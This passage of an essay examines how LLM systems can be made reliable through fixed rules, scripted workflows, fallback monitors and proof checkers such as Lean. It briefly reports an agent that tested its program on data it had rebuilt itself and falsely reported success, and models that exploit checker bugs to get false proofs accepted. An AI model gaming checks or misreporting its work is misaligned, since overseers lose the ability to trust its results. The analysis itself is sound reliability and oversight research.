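Researchers could reach these conclusions because people crash fairly often, which made the statistical test that driverless cars passed far easier than the one Butler and Finelli found infeasible. People have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles. By the rule of three, a car would need about 14 million miles without such a crash to show that it does better. At an average of 20 miles per hour, the human rate is about four serious crashes per million hours, some 4,000 times the limit for a catastrophic aircraft failure.

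Waymo says its cars have driven too few miles to compare their death rate meaningfully with that of human drivers on the same roads. Even 271.3 million miles without a fatal crash would show only that the fatal crash rate is below about 1.1 per 100 million miles.

An easier test is sometimes appropriate. If a machine takes over a job that people do badly, it reduces harm by making fewer serious mistakes than they do, even if its failure rate would be unacceptable in an aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini made this point in 1993 about robotic surgery. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation modelling study, which found that introducing slightly safer driverless cars early could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

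The standard a self-driving car must meet depends on which human drivers it is compared with. The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, as well as old cars with fewer safety features. A sober driver in a new car is a stricter standard, but nobody records how many miles such drivers cover. Insurance claims allow a partial comparison. Waymo reports that over 25 million miles, its cars had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for bodily injury than drivers of recent models. The reductions were almost the same when compared with drivers in general.

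### How far the case carries over to language models

The cars show that step 5 of the argument is too broad. A learned system's record can justify using it in a high-stakes job, even without a proven bound on its errors. But most of that record came after the cars were on the road. Waymo says it uses a safety case, a structured argument backed by tests, to decide whether a new software version is safe enough, and uses the crash statistics as a later check. Its published figures also pool many versions of the software, so they are weaker evidence about the newest one.

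A crash is easy to notice, and US regulators have required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles since 2021. When a language model gives a wrong dose or invents a legal precedent, the error may go unnoticed for months, and nobody may ever trace it to the model. Calculating a crash rate also requires mileage. According to IIHS, Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily and other companies don't, so it's impossible to know how often their cars crash. The published study, *Rise of the machines*, concludes that reading the crash reports one by one will not be sustainable as fleets grow. Counting harmful answers among millions of conversations would be much harder.

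Self-driving cars also perform one task, in a limited number of cities and without much snow, and police have recorded the human error rate for decades. Chatbot users can ask about anything, and for most of what they ask, nobody has measured how often a person would get it wrong.

The comparison works better for an LLM with a single, fixed job. Suppose a hospital uses one unchanging version to sort referral letters by urgency. To show that it dangerously misjudges fewer than one letter in 10,000, the on-demand figure for SIL 4, clinicians would have to check 30,000 randomly chosen letters and find no dangerous error. At five minutes each, that is 2,500 hours of work, which a large hospital system could manage. Showing a rate of one in a million would take 250,000 hours. The hospital could also have its staff sort the same letters to learn how often they make such mistakes.

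The result would apply only to that version of the model and to similar letters. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a system's reliability is always specific to its environment, and that nobody knows how to convert a figure from one environment to another. If the hospital began receiving letters from a new region, or the supplier updated the model, the clinicians would have to check a new sample. They would need the same number of letters whether or not the model was deterministic.

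## Putting fixed rules and programs around a language model

Many engineers who want determinism give the LLM a smaller part of the job and use conventional software for the rest, instead of trying to make the model itself repeatable.

For example, a shop could use an LLM to read the amount and the reason from a customer's refund request. A fixed rule then approves refunds of up to $100 for items that were damaged or never arrived, and refuses all others. The rule takes a few lines of code, and a tester can check every branch, including the case of exactly $100.

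Suppose the shop gets 10,000 requests a month and the model misreads 1% of them, so about 100 reach the rule with wrong data. Some of these errors are harmless. For example, confusing "never arrived" with "damaged" doesn't change the result, because both lead to approval. But the rule can't detect the other errors. If a customer writes, "I bought two identical lamps for $84 and one came broken," and the model enters $84 instead of $42, the rule approves the wrong amount. Making the model deterministic would not by itself lower the 1% error rate.

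The rule does limit the damage, because no automatic refund can exceed $100, whatever the model does. If the model misreads 100 requests, the shop loses at most $10,000 in wrong payments. Step 3 of the argument against LLMs is that no engineering method puts a bound on their errors, but a few lines of code bound this kind of loss. This bound is loose because the 1% is only an estimate. If the model misread every request, the limit would be $1 million a month. The cap also doesn't help a customer whose valid claim the model misreads as a change of mind.

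### Forcing an answer into the right form

The rule needs its data in a fixed form, such as a dollar amount and one reason from a list. Constrained decoding guarantees that form. A developer writes a grammar that defines which texts are valid. Before each token, the software works out which tokens could continue a valid text, sets the probability of all others to zero, and scales up the rest:

q_i = p_i / (sum of p_j over all allowed tokens j)

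Here p_i is the model's original probability for an allowed token and q_i is the new one. The software then picks a token as usual. This works at any temperature, so even a model that draws its answers at random fills in the form correctly every time, unless it reaches a length limit first.

The content can still be false, and the grammar can even introduce errors. Suppose the permitted reasons are "damaged", "wrong size" and "never arrived", and a customer complains about the colour of a slightly scratched lamp. Without a grammar, the model would write "wrong colour" 59.4% of the time, "damaged" 40% and "wrong size" 0.6%. With the grammar, the model can still start with "wrong", which has a probability of 60%, because "wrong size" is permitted. The only word it can write next is "size", so it outputs "wrong size" 60% of the time, a hundred times as often as without the grammar. With greedy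 decoding, it would output "wrong size" every time.

If the grammar allows only the listed reasons, the model has to give one of them even when none fits. The shop can avoid this by adding "other" to the list, explaining it in the prompt, and sending requests marked "other" to staff.

Developers can apply such masks freely to models they run themselves. With hosted models, the provider decides how much control developers get, as O'Reilly points out.

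### Leaving exact work to exact tools

A second design uses ordinary programs for lookups and calculations, because output in a valid format can still contain a wrong number. The model writes a request that names a tool and its inputs, a conventional program runs the tool, and the result is added to the model's text. The final answer is as reliable as the tool if the model chooses the right tool, gives it the right inputs and reports the result correctly.

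*FlashScript* (Sabouri, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had correct written instructions for analysing website traffic but added up the daily visits in its own reasoning, without using a tool, and got the total wrong. A one-line program would have calculated the total correctly.

At the refund desk, the amount should come from the shop's order records instead of the customer's message. The model then only has to read the order number and identify the item. A misread order number will usually match no order, or one that belongs to somebody else, and a program can detect both. But if the model picks the wrong item from the right order, the lookup returns the price of that item instead of the one the customer meant.

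The shop could also keep the amount the model read and compare it with the order. Suppose this check stops 80 of the 100 misread requests, along with 50 that the model read correctly, perhaps because those customers included the delivery charge. Of the 9,870 requests that pass, 20 are wrong. The error rate among automatically processed requests falls from 1% to 0.2%, but the number of correct ones also falls, from 9,900 to 9,850. Staff have to deal with the 130 requests the check stopped.

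A November 2026 benchmark of six such reliability layers found the same pattern. According to InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test*, voting and self-correction did not recover accuracy and only withheld doubtful records. Deterministic checks did better than paid models. InfoQ recommends replacing generated answers with lookups where possible and measuring yield as well as accuracy. Yield can be written as

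yield = a × (1 − f)

where a is the share of records that the model extracts correctly and f is the share of those that the checks wrongly withhold. Checks that only withhold records can never raise the yield above a. Engineers who want more correct records therefore have to improve the extraction first.

Voting did correct errors in the Towers of Hanoi experiment, where the model's mistakes were rare and mostly random. A model that reads the same ambiguous message several times is more likely to repeat the same mistake. Deterministic checks could also have done well for this reason, because they use order records, which contain information the message lacks. A second model may only misread the message again.

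### Scripts that call the model at set points

Lookups don't help if the agent skips them. Shrivastava (2026), in *Intro to Agent Script Language Fundamentals*, notes that a prompt can instruct an LLM to verify a customer before it shares order details, but can't guarantee that it will do so every time. In a scripted workflow, code controls the order of the steps and calls the model only for particular ones.

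In February 2026, Shrivastava's employer, the business software company Salesforce, released a system of this kind after finding that its earlier agents could take different routes through the same workflow. Developers write an agent in Agent Script, a language that mixes ordinary program logic with prompts. A compiler turns the script into a graph of steps. An engine follows the graph, runs the logic as code, and calls the model at steps that contain a prompt.

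Salesforce illustrates this with a bank transfer:

1. The agent collects the two account numbers and the amount from the customer.
2. Code checks that all three are present and that the amount is above zero.
3. Code compares the amount with the transfer limit.
4. Code fetches the balance and checks that it covers the transfer.
5. Only if every check succeeds does code set a variable called validation_passed to true.

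Until then, the engine leaves the transfer off the list of tools it gives the model, so the model can't make the transfer early, whatever the customer says.

The checks establish that the transfer is permitted, but not that it is the one the customer wanted. If the model records $500 as $50, or confuses two of the customer's accounts, the transfer can pass every check. Asking the customer to confirm the details would catch many such errors. The model also usually chooses the workflow for a request, so it could start the wrong one, which would then run exactly as written.

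Salesforce warns of several mistakes developers can make in the script. If they let the model set the variable that unlocks an action, access to that action depends on the model again. The block of code that runs before each model call also runs again after every tool call, so a payment placed there could go out twice. One display setting ends the turn before the final checks run. These are ordinary programming errors, and a deterministic engine repeats them every time.

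A workflow that restarts after a crash can also repeat a payment. Stack Overflow describes software that records each completed step in a database. After a restart, the workflow skips the recorded steps and reuses their results. The payment service must also recognise a repeated request, in case the crash came after the payment but before the workflow recorded it.

A controlled study supports moving rules from prompts into code. Qiu, Ye and colleagues at Alibaba (2025), in *Blueprint First, Model Second*, had agents plan multi-day trips from a database of flights, hotels and restaurants. The plans had to follow common-sense rules, such as returning to the starting city and never visiting a restaurant twice, and user requirements, such as a budget. The team wrote the workflow as code and called the model only for bounded choices, such as picking a restaurant from those still allowed. This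 system produced a fully acceptable plan for 35.6% of requests, compared with 18.0% for ATLAS, a multi-agent system from Google. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.

Better information about the rules could explain part of that gap, so the researchers put all their rules into the prompts of three other systems and tested them on 100 requests. The best of the three scored 24.5, while the scripted system scored 37.2. A model given the rule "visit each restaurant at most once" may still break it on day six, but it can't pick a restaurant that the code has removed from the list.

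The direction of this result is more trustworthy than its size. Applying the team's definition of the score to the scripted system's figures from the main experiment gives about 71, so it is unclear what the 37.2 measures. The paper also counts only 11 violations of the common-sense rules in 1,000 plans, yet reports that 46% of the scripted system's plans broke at least one of them.

Even with the script, nearly two thirds of the plans failed. These plans broke the users' explicit requirements more often than ATLAS's did, 336 times against 265. The team attributes this to a workflow built mainly around the unstated rules. The script's advantage over the best competitor was also much smaller with Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 40% to 35%. In simulated science experiments, both the script and an ordinary agent failed at growing plants and working out inheritance, because nobody could write down the procedure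 in advance.

Alibaba also uses such scripts to diagnose faults on its servers. One diagnostic step pauses a program while copying its memory, so engineers first have to take the server out of service, or users will notice the delay. Before the team added a check for this, about six copies per quarter ran on servers that were still in use. Afterwards there were none. This rule is well suited to enforcement in code because a program can easily test the condition and a violation does real harm. Engineers still review the model's diagnoses. They accept about 60% unchanged and another 30% after a minor edit.

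### Programs that a model writes once

Writing such scripts takes expert work, but a model can do much of it. In a fourth design, a model writes a program for a recurring task, people or other programs test it, and the program then runs without the model.

García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution*, tested this on three tasks in a simulated set of phone apps, such as moving the wake-up alarm 40 minutes earlier and switching off the others. An agent first carried out each task many times with different data. A second agent read the records of these runs and wrote a program made of three kinds of step:

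- **Execute** steps run ordinary code and never call a model.
- **Decide** steps ask a model to choose from a list, and the program rejects any answer that isn't on it.
- **Generate** steps ask a model for free text. The program checks the format of the text but can't check whether it is true.

The finished programs contained no generate steps, and the one for deleting songs by release date never called a model. The programs succeeded on all 30 new cases, while the original agent succeeded on 29. A typical run took 0.6 seconds instead of 46 and cost about a hundredth as much. After 31 to 50 uses, the savings had covered the cost of the recorded runs and of writing the program.

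By the rule of three, thirty successes show only that the failure rate is probably below about 10%. The test also varied the users and their data, but every form of the request had already appeared in the recorded runs. When the second agent saw only one recorded run, its program handled four of ten new alarm requests and two of ten song requests, because the agent had treated details of that run as part of the procedure. With three runs, its program handled all ten of each.

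Sabouri and colleagues, at the University of Southern California and Microsoft, compared the approach with agents on 120 data analysis tasks. Each task ran three times:

| | Agent | Agent with written instructions | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 89% | 97% | 100% |
| Correct in all three runs | 79% | 96% | 100% |
| Same outcome as in the first run | 82% | 99% | 100% |
| Average time | 4.3 seconds | 4.4 seconds | 1.5 seconds |

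When the team combined up to ten requests in one prompt, the agent with instructions got only about 23% right, while the programs got everything right. If the agent had made independent errors at its usual rate of 3%, it would still have got about 74% right with ten requests. It seemed to mix up the instructions for different requests, which can't happen with separate programs.

The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so a stronger one might have narrowed the gap. All 120 requests came from 12 templates, and the team could turn every judgement about the data into a fixed rule. The team did not test questions that are hard to reduce to fixed rules, such as whether a rental advertisement looks like a scam.

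Both teams found that a program can pass a test for the wrong reason. In an early attempt by García-Carrasco and colleagues, the second agent rebuilt the music data it had seen, ran its program on that copy and reported success. In the other study, one request was for a comparison of percentage growth, but the recorded run had compared totals. Both methods happened to give the same answer on that data, so the grader accepted the run. The agent's written instructions then repeated the shortcut, and its accuracy on that kind of request fell to 67%, from 87% without instructions. The agent that wrote the program noticed the error because its own instructions required it to plan first.

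*Auto* (2026) describes another system of this kind. It concludes that many methods can guess a program and that "the hard part is refusing the guesses that are wrong".

### When the process may vary

*Non-Determinism Doesn't Matter* (sklar.rocks, 2026) is by an engineer who once objected to AI-written software because the model's output varies. The post argues that only the result has to be exact and the process can vary. Two human programmers also write different code for the same task, and nobody minds if both programs work.

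The experiment with phone apps supports this. García-Carrasco and colleagues had the second agent write each of the three programs three times from the same records. The nine programs had between 13 and 20 steps, and some used code to read the request while others used a model, but all nine solved every test case. Forcing the agent to write the same program each time would not have improved these results.

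Unlike a neural network, a finished program also has code that an assessor can read. Critical software would still need its full set of requirements and documents, but the assessor could trace them to the code. Step 5 of the argument is therefore much weaker for work that a program can do entirely, because the LLM is no longer running when the system is in use.

This works only if the program's inputs are as well defined as dates, prices and song titles. Customers can describe a broken lamp in many ways, and code that looks for a dollar sign will miss "forty-two bucks". So the refund program still has to call a model for every message, and the model will again misread 1% of them. Sabouri and colleagues acknowledge that their method "does not remove nondeterminism; it localizes it". The system in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) writes programs that also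 call a model when they have to interpret meaning. That model has no tools and only returns a value, so a malicious web page can't make it take an action, but the model can still return the wrong value.

Keeping the model call in one place does make it easier to test. Staff can measure how often the model misreads messages in a real sample, as the hospital's clinicians would with referral letters. Testing is harder for banks that use AI to draft reports of suspicious transactions. Each report is a new text, so a bank can set the test cases in advance but not the wording. InfoQ's *Engineering Around Non-Determinism* recommends running each new version on a fixed set of reference cases before release and having people review the drafts.

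### A simple controller in reserve

A design called Simplex lets control engineers use a component they can't verify. It combines a complex controller that performs well but may fail, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that switches to the simple one before the system leaves its safe limits. Crenshaw (2008) credits the design to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity".

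Sorting a list shows the principle. A fast but untrusted program sorts it, and a short verified program checks that the items are in order and that none is missing or added. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, a slow but verified program sorts the original list. The final list is always correct, even if the untrusted program returns random output. The guarantee does not require the untrusted part to be deterministic, and a person could do that part instead of a computer.

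Physical systems are harder, because the monitor has to act before anything has gone wrong. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, applied the design to neural networks that controlled a small rover and a pendulum that a moving arm must balance upright. For a system like the pendulum, engineers look for a quantity V that they can compute from its angles and speeds. V is zero at perfect balance, and the simple controller always reduces it as long as

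V ≤ c

for some limit c. From any state inside this limit, the simple controller can bring the pendulum back to balance. The monitor therefore lets the neural network work while V is safely below c and switches before V gets there, with a margin for the delay in switching. The rover's surroundings were too complicated for such a calculation, so the team set limits on matters such as speed and distance from obstacles. In both systems, the switch dealt with unsafe behaviour by the networks.

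Engineers can often prove safety for only some of the states that are actually safe, so the monitor interrupts the complex controller earlier than necessary. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) reduces this problem by switching between several verified controllers. The paper's robot stayed safe when the researchers deliberately introduced faults.

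Several recent projects apply the idea to AI agents and advisers. In *GURU* (2026), designed for critical engineering work, learned agents do the demanding tasks, validated conventional software serves as a backup, and a rules engine chooses between the two. *ADMITBench* (2026) has an LLM propose actions for industrial plants and a separate program decide whether each one is permissible, but states that this does not carry over Simplex's formal guarantees. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes adapting such methods to LLM agents as an open question.

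One difficulty is finding a safe fallback. A rover can stop, and a shop can hand its refund requests to staff, but a hospital system that stops during an emergency may do as much harm as one that gives the wrong answer.

The monitor also needs something it can measure. At the refund desk, it could add up the day's refunds and hand all further requests to staff once the total passed $3,000. That would limit the losses if the model suddenly began approving everything, but it would not catch the $84 refund for a $42 lamp, which is within every limit and wrong only because of what the customer's message meant.

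## Letting a model propose and a proof checker decide

The refund for the broken lamp gets through because no program can detect from the data that $84 is wrong. When someone can state exactly what makes an answer right, a program can test every answer before anyone uses it. In this method, which engineers call generate-and-check, an untrusted model proposes answers and a small deterministic program accepts only those that pass. For example, if a model answers that 8,051 is 83 × 97, the program checks this by multiplying the two numbers, regardless of how the model found them.

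Suppose each independent attempt succeeds with probability q. The search always takes one attempt, and with probability 1 − q it has to start again, so the expected number of attempts N satisfies

N = 1 + (1 − q) × N, which gives N = 1/q

A model that is right once in 1,000 tries needs 1,000 attempts on average to find a correct proof. The failed attempts take time and money, but the proof checker rejects them all.

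That holds only if the checker never accepts a wrong answer. If it accepts one with probability e, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

(1 − q) × e / (q + (1 − q) × e)

A less accurate model needs a more reliable checker. If a checker passes one in every 1,000 wrong answers, about 0.1% of the answers it accepts will be wrong when the model is right half the time. When the model is right once in 1,000 tries, about 50% will be wrong.

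### What Lean does

The best-known checker is Lean, a language in which people write mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Leonardo de Moura developed the first version at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that computer code was correct. Mathematicians adopted it later.

A Lean file contains a statement and a proof of it. A large body of software helps the user write the proof and turns it into elementary steps. A much smaller program, the kernel, then checks each step and rejects the proof if any breaks the rules of logic. Only the kernel has to be right, even if the rest of the software and the person or model that wrote the proof make many mistakes.

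### The proofs of 2026

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The conjecture comes from linear programming, the mathematics of finding the best plan under given limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule. The permitted plans form a many-sided solid, with one flat side, or facet, for each limit. The simplex method, a standard way to find the best plan, moves along the solid's edges from corner to corner. Early in the subject's history, Warren Hirsch asked whether n − d edges are always enough to get from any corner to any other, where n is the number of facets and d is the number of dimensions.

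Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but it exceeded Hirsch's limit on the number of edges by only about 5%. Mathematicians then asked whether some polynomial in n and d, such as n² × d, limits the number of edges. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, recalls running a public collaboration in 2010 that tried to settle the question either way. OpenAI's model proved that no polynomial is large enough.

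In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, the optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts believes the result because it comes with a Lean certificate, though she had not looked at the proof when she wrote. She also passes on an AI's estimate that the smallest solid in the construction has 10^(10^19) dimensions. No computer could store a single corner of such an object, so nobody could have found the counterexample by testing cases, but a proof of finite length still covers it.

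The second result came earlier in the month from a startup, Physical Superintelligence, which ran a non-public Anthropic model. It concerns how many times a computer must look at its input, a long string of 0s and 1s, to answer a yes-or-no question about it. A quantum computer sometimes needs exponentially fewer looks than an ordinary one, but most known examples rely on a pattern hidden in the input. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis suspected that quantum computers have no such advantage on random inputs, which almost never have a pattern.

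Aaronson and Ambainis reduced the question to one about polynomials. After T looks at the input, the quantum computer's chance of answering "yes" is a polynomial in the input bits, with degree at most 2T and values between 0 and 1. They conjectured that if this polynomial varies noticeably, flipping some single bit changes it noticeably on average. An ordinary computer can then read that bit, find the most influential bit of what remains, and continue until the answer hardly depends on the unread bits. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the system had a complete proof during the third day of its run, Lean accepted it, and the system then improved the result twice.

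Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, had not yet understood the proof but cites the Lean certificate and the human experts who have gone through it as reasons to believe it. In 2019, Aaronson blogged about an earlier attempted proof that turned out to be wrong.

These results are strong evidence against step 5 of the argument, that LLMs should not be the core technology where errors are intolerable. The models supplied the ideas, and nobody had to know their error rate. But a checker can't guarantee that a model will find an answer when one is needed. Aaronson, for example, was surprised that the conjecture was missing from the hundreds of results OpenAI had released in October, and assumes that OpenAI had tried it.

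The October release also shows that errors can get through without a check. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, counts 722 papers in the release, about 45% of them with some Lean code. OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error. Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that some results without Lean code "could have issues".

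### When the checker is wrong

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI help, that Lean accepted. The conjecture is that if you keep halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1, you always reach 1. The disproof was invalid because it relied on a bug in Lean's kernel. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the kernel failed to check one part of certain definitions, so it could accept a proof of a contradiction. The developers published a fix an hour after someone reported the bug. Until then, the kernel, which is deterministic, would have accepted the false proof every time, much as the Pentium repeated its wrong divisions.

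A second kernel, written independently in another language, is supposed to catch such errors. But a week-old version of the main one, nanoda, also accepted the disproof because of an unrelated bug. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026), a developer of the rival system Isabelle, knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a system's own kernel. Such cases appeared a few days later, when an OpenAI cybersecurity model found further mistakes in Lean's kernel and, as de Moura reports, nanoda caught all of them. However, these came from a deliberate search, not from proofs that anyone had relied on.

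De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) describes four additional kernels that now come with Lean. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close human supervision and proved it consistent, meaning it can't accept a contradiction as long as standard set theory contains none. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the kernel but not in the compiler that turns it into machine instructions. So Lean's developers translated con-leche into Rust, which has a different compiler, and proved that the translation follows the same procedure.

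Software outside the kernel can also mislead users. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, shows a few lines of nonsense that Lean displayed with the marks of a correct proof. The fault was in a routine that cuts up text.

None of this casts much doubt on the year's main results. To pass, a false proof would have to exploit a bug in every kernel that checks it, and experts have read at least the Aaronson-Ambainis proof. But the Collatz episode shows that models search for any proof a checker will accept, including false ones that exploit its bugs, so a checker that was good enough to catch honest human errors may not be good enough for checking models' proofs.

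### Proving the wrong statement

A perfect checker confirms only that the proof fits the statement in the file. Fermat's Last Theorem is that a^n + b^n never equals c^n for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Xena gives a two-line version in Lean that is false, because Lean's standard whole numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

Lean would never accept a proof of that false statement, but a misstatement can also turn a hard problem into an easy one. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, did this on purpose with Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In Lean, subtracting a larger whole number from a smaller one gives 0. If the formal statement requires the sum of the two primes minus the target to be 0, instead of requiring the sum to equal the target, then 3 and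 3 "solve" every even target from 6 upwards. For a target of 20, Lean computes 6 − 20 as 0. Six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because the statement in the file is true, even though it isn't Goldbach's conjecture.

A person who knows Lean can usually spot such a slip in a short statement, but some statements are long. The startup Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups, one of the largest theorems in mathematics. A Xena post reports that the statement's meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions.

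Readers may also assume that Lean code proves more than it does. Of 290 OpenAI theorems that came with code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) find that OpenAI's Lean proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not follow the written one. Lean has therefore verified the theorem as stated in Lean, but the argument in the paper could still contain a mistake. That matters to a mathematician who wants to understand why the theorem holds, while an engineer who needs only the result can rely on the Lean version.

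### Programs that come with proofs

The same method works for software, which is closer to high-stakes practice than pure mathematics is. The model writes a specification, a program, and a proof that the program meets the specification. A verifier then checks that the proof is valid, which establishes that the program meets the specification for every possible input. Testing generally can't establish this because it covers only some inputs.

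The specification has to be complete. If it requires only that a sorting program's output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it.

In September 2025, models could already write many verified programs when people supplied the specification, but their success rate depended on the language. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) tested GPT-5 on the same set of about 157 tasks in two languages. GPT-5 produced verified programs for 76.4% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, and 30.7% in Verus, a verification tool for the mainstream language Rust.

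*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,006 programming competition problems in Verus. The best, GPT-5.5, wrote correct code for 97.51% of them from a plain description. It wrote a correct specification for 57.16%, and a valid proof for only 13.82% even when it was given the right specification and code. When it had to do all three steps itself, it succeeded on 6.76%.

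The team's repeated trials also test the 1/q rule. On 200 of the problems, GPT-5.5 proved 10.5% on the first try. If every try at every problem had had that chance of success, ten tries would have solved 1 − 0.895^10, or about 67%, but they solved only 20.5%. Most of the failures were on problems the model couldn't do, for which q is close to zero and the expected wait is very long. Showing the model the verifier's error messages helped far more than fresh attempts did, and after ten rounds of repair it had proved 48.5%.

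Newer models do much better at proofs, on different and probably easier problems. Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, had four models write a specification and then a program for each of 400 tasks in four mainstream languages. A program independently compared each specification with a list of requirements that people had drawn up. These are the results for the strongest model, Claude Sonnet 5, with 100 tasks per language and one attempt at each:

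| Language | Verified against its own specification | Verified, and the specification was complete | Verified when people supplied the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 73 | 30 | 87 |
| Java | 90 | 65 | 96 |
| Rust | 96 | 68 | 98 |
| Python | 79 | 76 | 95 |

Of the 338 programs from this model that passed the verifier, 99 had an incomplete specification. Across all four models, 71% of programs passed but only about 44% also had a complete specification, so roughly 38% of the programs that passed were checked against an incomplete one. The true figure may be somewhat lower, because the comparison counted specifications it couldn't parse as incomplete. With a method that listed the requirements first and repaired failed programs, 65.5% of Claude Sonnet 5's programs passed with a complete specification.

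The last column is encouraging because, given a good specification, the model nearly always produced a program that provably met it. The weak point is now the specification rather than the proof, and a checker can't help get the specification right.

*Verus-SpecGym* (2026) lists several ways models get specifications wrong: the specifications may omit conditions on the input, reject correct outputs, or accept incorrect ones. Only the last error lets a faulty program pass with a valid proof. The others mostly make a correct program harder or impossible to verify, so someone is likely to notice.

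People make these mistakes too. Experts reviewed every specification in Xie and colleagues' benchmark, but automatic tests with deliberately wrong outputs still exposed 60 incomplete ones. One task was to return the first and last positions of a number in a list, or −1 if it wasn't there, and the specification would have accepted −9 and −8. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) found faulty reference specifications for 16 of 188 problems (8.5%) in another published benchmark. These were short, well-defined exercises. Even a sound proof does not show a failure rate of one in 10,000 if the specification has a 6% to 9% chance of being faulty. Tests like those that exposed the 60 are an easy remedy, because they can be run on a specification before anyone proves anything.

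A much larger project took that precaution from the start. Python has no exact written definition, so the language is whatever its main implementation, CPython, does. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had Claude Opus 5.5 copy CPython's functions into Lean line by line. The agents tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it, and a second agent had to approve the work. By November they had accepted 4,071 functions, about 16% of CPython, with 613,318 lines of Lean. The work also produced 418 bug reports, and about 55 of the bugs let ordinary code crash Python or corrupt its memory. But only testing checks that the Lean copy matches the real program, so if the copy is wrong for an input that nobody tried, any theorem that depends on that behavior is also wrong about CPython.

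### Turning company rules into logic

Some companies now apply the same idea to chatbots. Amazon Web Services sells a tool called Automated Reasoning checks. A customer uploads a policy document, a language model turns it into logical rules, and a person reviews them. When the chatbot answers a question, language models translate the question and answer into the terms used in the rules. A conventional program called a solver then checks whether the answer follows from the rules, contradicts them, or depends on facts that nobody has stated.

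The shop's refund policy would become something like

refund allowed = (amount ≤ 100) and (damaged or never arrived)

Suppose a customer asks about a $60 lamp with a scratch, and the chatbot promises a refund. The translator has to decide whether a scratch counts as damage. The solver confirms the answer if the translator sets "damaged" to true and rejects it if the translator sets it to false. Either way, the solver correctly applies the rule to the value it receives. A mistake in the rules is worse because the rules apply to every customer. If the policy allows returns "within 30 days" and the model counts from the order date instead of the delivery date, the tool will keep confirming wrong answers until somebody notices.

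Amazon's researchers try to catch errors of the first kind by translating each answer several times and comparing the results. Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (2025), report that their method exceeds 99% soundness, which they describe as a near-zero rate of false positives. The method is a useful filter, but it relies on language models and its soundness is measured, not proved. Repeated translations can also share the same misreading.

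Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical text, and that the problem is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops. This is a worst-case result, so a shop can't use it to estimate how often its returns policy will be mistranslated, but it does mean no supplier can promise a translator that is always faithful.

### Guaranteed safe AI

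The most ambitious version of generate-and-check would cover an AI system's effects on the physical world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set it out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), whose authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Their design has three parts:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
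- A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee may be a bound on a probability. A verifier might show that a controller for an electricity grid has a probability of at most ε of causing a blackout in any year. According to step 3 of the argument, nobody can give such a bound for LLMs, but the bound on the controller would hold however random the AI that designed it was.

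The bound is conditional on the world model. If δ is the probability that the model is wrong in a way that matters, then all that follows about the real grid is

P(blackout) ≤ ε + δ

With ε at one in a million and δ at 1%, the proof supports a limit of about 1%, and making ε smaller would hardly change that. Tightening the limit requires a smaller δ. Only observation of the real grid can measure δ, so the limits of testing apply again.

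When the paper appeared, Dalrymple was already leading a £59 million programme on this design, Safeguarded AI, at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government body that funds high-risk research. Under the original plan, some teams would build mathematical tools for world models and proofs, others would develop AI that could use the tools, and others would try them out in areas such as energy. In late 2025 ARIA dropped the dedicated AI development effort, because it expected general-purpose models to be able to do that work soon, and concentrated on the tools. The mathematics of 2026 bears out that expectation for proofs, but it is much weaker evidence about world models, because a mathematical conjecture doesn't need one.

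### Can anyone write the specification?

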